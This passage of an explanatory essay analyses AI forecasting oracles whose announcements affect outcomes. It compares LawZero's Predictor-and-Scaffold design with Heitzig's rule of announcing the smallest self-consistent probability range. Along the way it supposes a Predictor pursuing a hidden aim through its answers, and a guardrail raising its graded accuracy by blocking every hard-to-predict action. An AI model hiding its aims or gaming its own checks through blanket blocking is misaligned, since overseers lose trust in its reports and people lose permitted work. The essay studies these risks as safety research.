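The ban on using observed effects applies only within a training run. If the system announces a 10% chance of a bank run and the bank survives, the developers may add both facts to the data for the next Predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is harmless because they enter the data as ordinary records, and the Predictor that made the announcement gains nothing from them.

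It needn't cause the drift seen in repeated retraining either. There, each new forecast copied the frequency of runs that followed the last one. A Predictor trained on each announcement together with its outcome can learn how depositors react, but only to the announcements that the Scaffold releases. If the Scaffold always announces 10%, the new data contain no evidence about the effects of announcing 60% or 90%, and any errors in those estimates remain.

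Selection between runs is harder to control. The paper rules out letting the results of deployment shape the choice of future Predictors. But a company breaks this rule when it drops a version after some embarrassing forecasts, and customers break it when they switch to the forecaster with the best record. LawZero can build the rule into its own training code, but it can't make the market follow it.

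The rule also doesn't restrict where the prior and the data come from. Somebody could select the data so that even a correctly computed posterior gave the forecasts they wanted, without any training step breaking consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and data are neutral, and treat deliberate manipulation of them as outside the scope of their argument.

### Who chooses between the answers that stay true

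The design moves the choice between a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run from the Predictor to the Scaffold, and so to whoever writes the Scaffold's criteria. Heitzig's objection that an oracle shouldn't have this discretion now applies to them.

Bengio and colleagues would answer that the choice is at least explicit, which is a considerable improvement. Under repeated retraining, what happened to the bank depended on whether the first forecast was above or below 60%, and this could go unnoticed. An auditor who reads the Scaffold's criteria can see which answer it will select and can object to it.

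Someone still has to define harm before the criteria can be applied. This is fairly easy for a bank run but harder for the startup in Heitzig's example, where a forecast of either a 10% or a 90% chance of success would prove accurate once announced. Success would be good for the founder and bad for a competitor, and the investors might have had better uses for their money. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of *H* a difficult question of values and leave it to the designers.

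LawZero's two papers differ on this point. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the answer that commits the system to least about the future. If that means the probability closest to 50%, the Scaffold would announce a 60% chance of a run, which is much worse for the bank than announcing 10%. The July paper allows the Scaffold to prefer the safer answer. That is better for depositors, but the system as a whole then chooses answers for their effects, even if the Predictor inside it doesn't. Heitzig would rather replace the choice with a fixed rule.

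### Beliefs that don't fit into words

Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report what it has learned internally "eliciting latent knowledge". A Predictor might internally represent that an announcement will start a bank run and still return a low probability of harm.

Bengio and colleagues partly address this with a second component, the Explainer. For a question about a bank run, it might propose statements such as "most depositors trust this newspaper" and "the bank can cover two days of withdrawals". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages the forecasts that follow from several sets of statements. If an answer was really chosen to serve an aim, either that aim should appear among the statements, where people can see it, or the statements should fail to fully explain the answer, which the training loss penalises.

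This works only for reasons the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements. The Predictor can also answer directly, without using the Explainer, which leaves no explanation to inspect. They argue that their safety bound doesn't require fully solving this problem, because a hidden aim would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors. The argument therefore again depends on such patterns being rare.

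### A design still on paper

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the July paper, claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". It also says that the result is a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems built around the Predictor. The theorem also doesn't cover several Predictors that affect one another, like the two companies' counterfactual oracles, which could sustain each other's bankruptcy forecasts.

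The July paper specifies what each part has to achieve but leaves much of the engineering open. It gives no finished algorithm for separating facts from claims, a step everything else depends on. LawZero would also have to train the Predictor from scratch on the rewritten data, because it is not supposed to start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model with their method as a cheaper first test. This could show whether the method makes forecasts more honest, but the model would keep what it had already learned from imitating people.

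In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first planned product is a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's next action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

A guardrail has more influence over events than a newspaper forecast, because its answer decides whether an action happens. When it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful. If developers rewarded a guardrail for the accuracy of its graded forecasts, it could raise its score by blocking every action whose result was hard to predict, since those forecasts would never be graded. Training it only on fixed data removes that incentive. But if the guardrail is too cautious, its own record will contain no evidence of the mistake.

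## Answering with a range instead of a single probability

In LawZero's design, somebody has to write the criteria for choosing between announcing a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run. Heitzig proposes to remove this choice by having the oracle announce a set of probabilities, usually a range, determined by a mathematical rule fixed in advance.

Heitzig accepts the oracle's influence, since that is why people consult one, but he worries that it can choose between several true answers. In his example, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be a true answer to the founder's question if the oracle announced it. An oracle that preferred one of these could decide whether her company survives without ever being wrong, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal the preference.

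This seems right about where a hidden aim could operate, because a system can pursue an aim through its answers only if it has more than one answer to choose from. Influence without choice can still do harm. If the only self-consistent forecast for a bank is an 80% chance of a run, announcing it may ruin the bank.

Other researchers had noticed the problem of choice in two online posts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that myopia may be nearly enough to make an oracle safe, depending on how dangerous it is to optimise for fixed points. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* suggests that an oracle trained to ignore its predictions' own effects could be safer if there is a single safe fixed point, or if one picked at random is likely to be safe. The bank-run example meets neither condition.

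### Which sets count as correct

Requiring only that the true probability fall inside the announced set once people have read it is too weak a test. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass, so the oracle can still choose between them, and the interval from 0 to 1 passes for any event.

Many sets in between pass too. In Heitzig's numerical version of the example, the founder's chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no information. If it announces a set whose lowest and highest members have midpoint *m* and are a distance *w* apart, her chance becomes

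*f(C)* = (1 − 0.6*w*) *g(m)* + 0.6*w* × 0.4,

where *C* is the set and *g* is the reaction to a single announced probability. A wide range unsettles people, which pulls the outcome back towards 40%. With these numbers, announcing "30% to 50%" makes the true chance about 32%, so the range passes. But if people took only the 30% from it and acted on that, the chance would drop to 22%, which is outside the range.

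Heitzig therefore requires strong self-consistency. A set has this property if it contains exactly the probabilities that arise when readers act on any part of it:

*C* = *F(C)*, where *F(C)* = {*f(C′)* : *C′* is a subset of *C*}.

"Exactly" means that the range must contain every probability that could arise and no others. The range from 30% to 50% fails because it leaves out some of them. The range from 0% to 100% is too wide, since no announcement in this example can push the founder's chance below 5% or above 95%.

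The subsets of any set include the empty set, which represents hearing no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set therefore contains the baseline of 40%, so {0.1} and {0.9} no longer qualify.

### Why there is always a smallest one

Several sets can be strongly self-consistent, so the rule needs one more instruction, which is to announce the smallest. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest one exists. The argument is short:

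1. Adding members to *C* can only add members to *F(C)*, because the larger set still has all the parts of the smaller one.
2. Call a set "closed under reactions" if every member of *F(C)* is already in *C*. The interval from 0 to 1 is such a set, so there is at least one.
3. Let *M* contain only the probabilities that all such sets share. Every part of *M* is also a part of each of these sets, so the reaction to it lies in each of them, and therefore in *M*. So *M* is closed under reactions too, and it is the smallest set that is.
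4. By step 1, *F(M)* is also closed under reactions. It lies inside *M*, and nothing smaller than *M* has this property, so *F(M)* = *M*.

Answering with a range doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous, as the fixed-point results from the 1950s do. In the wheat example where the growers' reaction jumped at 50%, the chance of a glut was always either 80% or 20%, and no single probability was correct. If the baseline is 70% and answering with a range also leads to a chance between 20% and 80%, the smallest self-consistent range is 20% to 80%, which is true but not very informative.

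To construct the set, the oracle starts with no information and repeatedly adds the probabilities that would result from announcing each subset of the numbers it has so far. If it announces nothing, the founder's chance is 40%. Announcing 40% would make her chance 31%, so the set becomes {0.40, 0.31}. Announcing 31% alone would give 23%, and announcing both numbers would give 27%, so the oracle adds these next. Four numbers have 16 subsets to check in the following round, and 16 numbers would have 65,536, so the work grows extremely fast.

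The result is also awkward to report, because Heitzig's computation gives every probability from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%. He therefore suggests allowing only intervals. The interval must then run exactly from the lowest to the highest probability that can arise, again counting the baseline. For the founder, this gives 10% to 40%, though Heitzig doesn't do this calculation himself.

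If people's reactions don't affect the event, as with tomorrow's rain, *F(C)* contains only the baseline, and the oracle announces a single probability as usual.

### The range for a bank run

With intervals, there is a simple case in which the oracle never has to consider sets of numbers. One end of the range is the baseline. The other is the equilibrium that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and asking again and again what would happen if the last answer were announced. Heitzig proves this under two conditions:

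- The reaction to a single probability is continuous and never falls as the announced probability rises.
- Announcing a range never produces a probability outside the span of the reactions to the individual numbers in it.

Heitzig doesn't apply the theorem to the bank-run function that Oesterheld and colleagues use, so the figures below are our own calculations. The function is continuous, and it rises everywhere except for a negligible dip at announced probabilities below 0.7%, which none of these ranges reach. We must assume the second condition, because the function doesn't describe how depositors react to ranges.

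| Chance of a run with no forecast | Repeated answers lead to | Announced range | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% to 30% | Between 10% and 24.6% |
| 59% | 10% | 10% to 59% | Between 10% and 58.8% |
| 61% | 90% | 61% to 90% | Between 61.2% and 90% |
| 70% | 90% | 70% to 90% | Between 71.8% and 90% |

Starting from 30%, the repeated answers are 24.6%, 19.5%, 15.5% and so on, approaching 10%. If the oracle rounds each range outwards to whole percentage points, it finishes sooner: the lower end moves from 30% to 24%, 19%, 15%, 12% and 10%, then stops. Heitzig shows that rounding outwards always makes the construction finish, and that the rounded answer is never more precise than the exact one.

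With a baseline of 30%, the ranges 10% to 60% and 10% to 90% are also self-consistent. The rule picks 10% to 30% because it lies inside both.

Heitzig rejects running the range from the baseline to the nearest stable equilibrium. For a bank with a baseline of 55%, the nearest stable equilibrium is 90%, so the range would be 55% to 90%. But a forecast of 55% leads to a true chance of 53.8%, which is already below that range, and repeated answers would continue down to 10%.

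### What the smallest range leaves out

Someone who reads "10% to 30%" doesn't learn that an announcement of 90% would also have come true. Heitzig defends this omission by arguing that a person who honestly starts at 30% would never arrive at 90%. He also offers a variant for those who want to treat all the equilibria alike. It uses the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every individual probability that would come true if announced. For the bank, this gives 10% to 90%, whether the baseline is 30% or 70%.

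The founder's range also becomes 10% to 90%. By Heitzig's formula, announcing that range makes her true chance of success 41%, whereas announcing 10% to 40% would make it 22%. Choosing the version that gives the wider range therefore nearly doubles her chances. A person has to make that choice, not the oracle, and making it once for all questions leaves much less room for favouritism than choosing an answer each time.

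The rule also takes no account of whether an outcome is good or bad. Heitzig considers this an advantage and proposes the rule as a criterion for the Scaffold in the design by Bengio and colleagues, which would otherwise need a human judgement about harm. With a baseline of 70%, however, a system following his rule announces 70% to 90%, and the chance of a run is then at least 71.8%. A Scaffold that preferred the safer answer would announce 10%, which would be equally true, and the bank would probably survive. Heitzig's rule is better if the main danger is that somebody abuses the discretion to choose, but its neutrality is a serious drawback if the people writing the criteria are trustworthy and agree that bank runs are bad.

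Sometimes the rule makes the answer less precise without any benefit. In the wheat example where the reaction was *f(p)* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, 60% was the only forecast that would stay correct, so an oracle restricted to self-consistent forecasts had no choice to make. With the baseline of 70% and the same assumption about ranges, the smallest range the rule allows is still 55% to 70%. A merchant renting storage would be better off with the single forecast of 60%.

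### How much depends on the baseline

In the table, raising the baseline from 59% to 61% changes the announced range from "10% to 59%" to "61% to 90%". Both ranges correctly describe what follows, but depositors would treat them as very different news. At exactly 60%, the answer is the single number 60%, because a forecast of 60% changes nothing.

An error of two percentage points in the baseline estimate can therefore change which range depositors read. The baseline is hard to estimate accurately because few cases without a forecast remain once people routinely consult an oracle.

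The baseline is also the answer that a counterfactual oracle would give. Heitzig objects that such answers describe the wrong world, but his range always includes that number. In the first row of the table, the 30% end is the chance without a forecast, and the true chance after the announcement can't be higher than 24.6%. Including the baseline in a range does less harm than giving it as the whole answer, but Heitzig's oracle still needs the counterfactual estimate, which is difficult to learn.

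### Making decisions with a range

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) explains why a set of probabilities can leave people undecided. The set ranks one action above another only if the first is at least as good under every probability in the set.

Suppose a small business would lose $10,000 in a run on its bank, and can move its account to another bank for $2,500. If the chance of a run is 70% to 90%, staying has an expected cost of $7,000 to $9,000, so the business should move. If the chance is 10% to 30%, the expected cost of staying is $1,000 to $3,000, and the choice depends on how the business uses the range. It would stay if it went by the midpoint, $2,000, but move if it went by the worst case, $3,000.

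The range can be useless when people most need advice. In Hudson's intensive care example, the baseline is the 90% chance of death without extra care, and the rule gives a range of 20% to 90%. Conditional forecasts would give doctors the same two numbers and also show which one applies with extra care.

Heitzig thinks ranges would be more useful in guardrails. With a limit of 20%, for example, a guardrail could allow another system's action if the estimated risk were 5% to 15%, block it if the risk were 25% to 60%, and refer it to a person if the risk were 10% to 30%. An uncertain estimate would then lead to more caution, which a single number can't ensure.

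### Why ranges are hard to reward

Developers can't simply replace the scoring rule with one that scores ranges. Singh and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule gives forecasters a strict incentive to report a set of probabilities honestly. If an honest report is never worse for the forecaster than a dishonest one, the rule has to give every forecast the same score.

A scoring rule that accepts ranges must give neither of two forecasters a reason to misreport. One is certain that the chance of a run is 20%, and must not gain by announcing 10% to 30% instead. The other believes only that the chance is somewhere from 10% to 30%, and must not lose by announcing that range instead of 20%, whichever probability in it is right. So if the chance is 20%, the two reports must get the same expected score. By the same argument, at every other probability in the range, announcing the range must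 score the same as announcing that probability. But the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the true probability, while under a strictly proper rule the expected scores of honest single forecasts form a curve. The two can match throughout the range only if the curve is straight there, and then the rule no longer rewards accuracy within the range.

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by adding randomness. The decision-maker tells the forecaster how likely it is to use each method of combining the probabilities in the set. After receiving the report, it draws one method at random, uses it to choose an action, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. Because any part of the set might determine the action, the forecaster has a reason to report all of it honestly. This wouldn't suit Heitzig's oracle very well, because a share of the benefit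 would give the oracle a stake in the outcome, which his proposal is meant to avoid.

Heitzig instead leaves the range unscored. A network inside the oracle predicts the probability of the event for each hypothetical announcement, and a separate search uses these predictions to find the smallest self-consistent set. Developers can use an ordinary proper scoring rule to score the network's prediction for the announcement they made. This avoids the impossibility result, but the network gets no feedback about announcements that nobody makes. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to those announcements as an open question.

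Related work suggests that strong reactions make this harder. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies how to predict a set of outcomes that contains the actual one with a chosen probability, when predictions affect the outcomes. Let *L* measure how strongly the outcomes respond. If *L* is below 1, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − *L*)², so an *L* of 0.9 requires about 100 times as many as an *L* of 0. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee sets that are both reliable and informative. The result doesn't transfer directly to ranges of probabilities, because these are sets of outcomes. But the slope of the bank-run function, which plays a similar role to *L*, exceeds 1 in places.

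### Getting a system to follow the rule

The proposal is new, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it or trained an oracle this way. Heitzig's theorems describe the answer that the rule selects, given people's reactions. They don't ensure that a trained network will estimate those reactions without favouring some outcome.

His one condition on training is that the network must not be rewarded or penalized for which set the search selects. Ordinary selection between networks by their track records could break this condition. Suppose the true baseline for a group of banks is 59%, and depositors always act on the higher end of a range. A network that estimates the baseline correctly leads the oracle to announce 10% to 59%, and 58.8% of the banks suffer runs. Another network overestimates the baseline by two points, so the oracle announces 61% to 90%, and 90% of the banks suffer runs.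 If both predict these rates correctly, their expected quadratic scores are about 0.52 and 0.82. A company that kept the network with the better record would keep the second one, and it would not discover the mistake about the baseline because it would have no banks without a forecast to compare.
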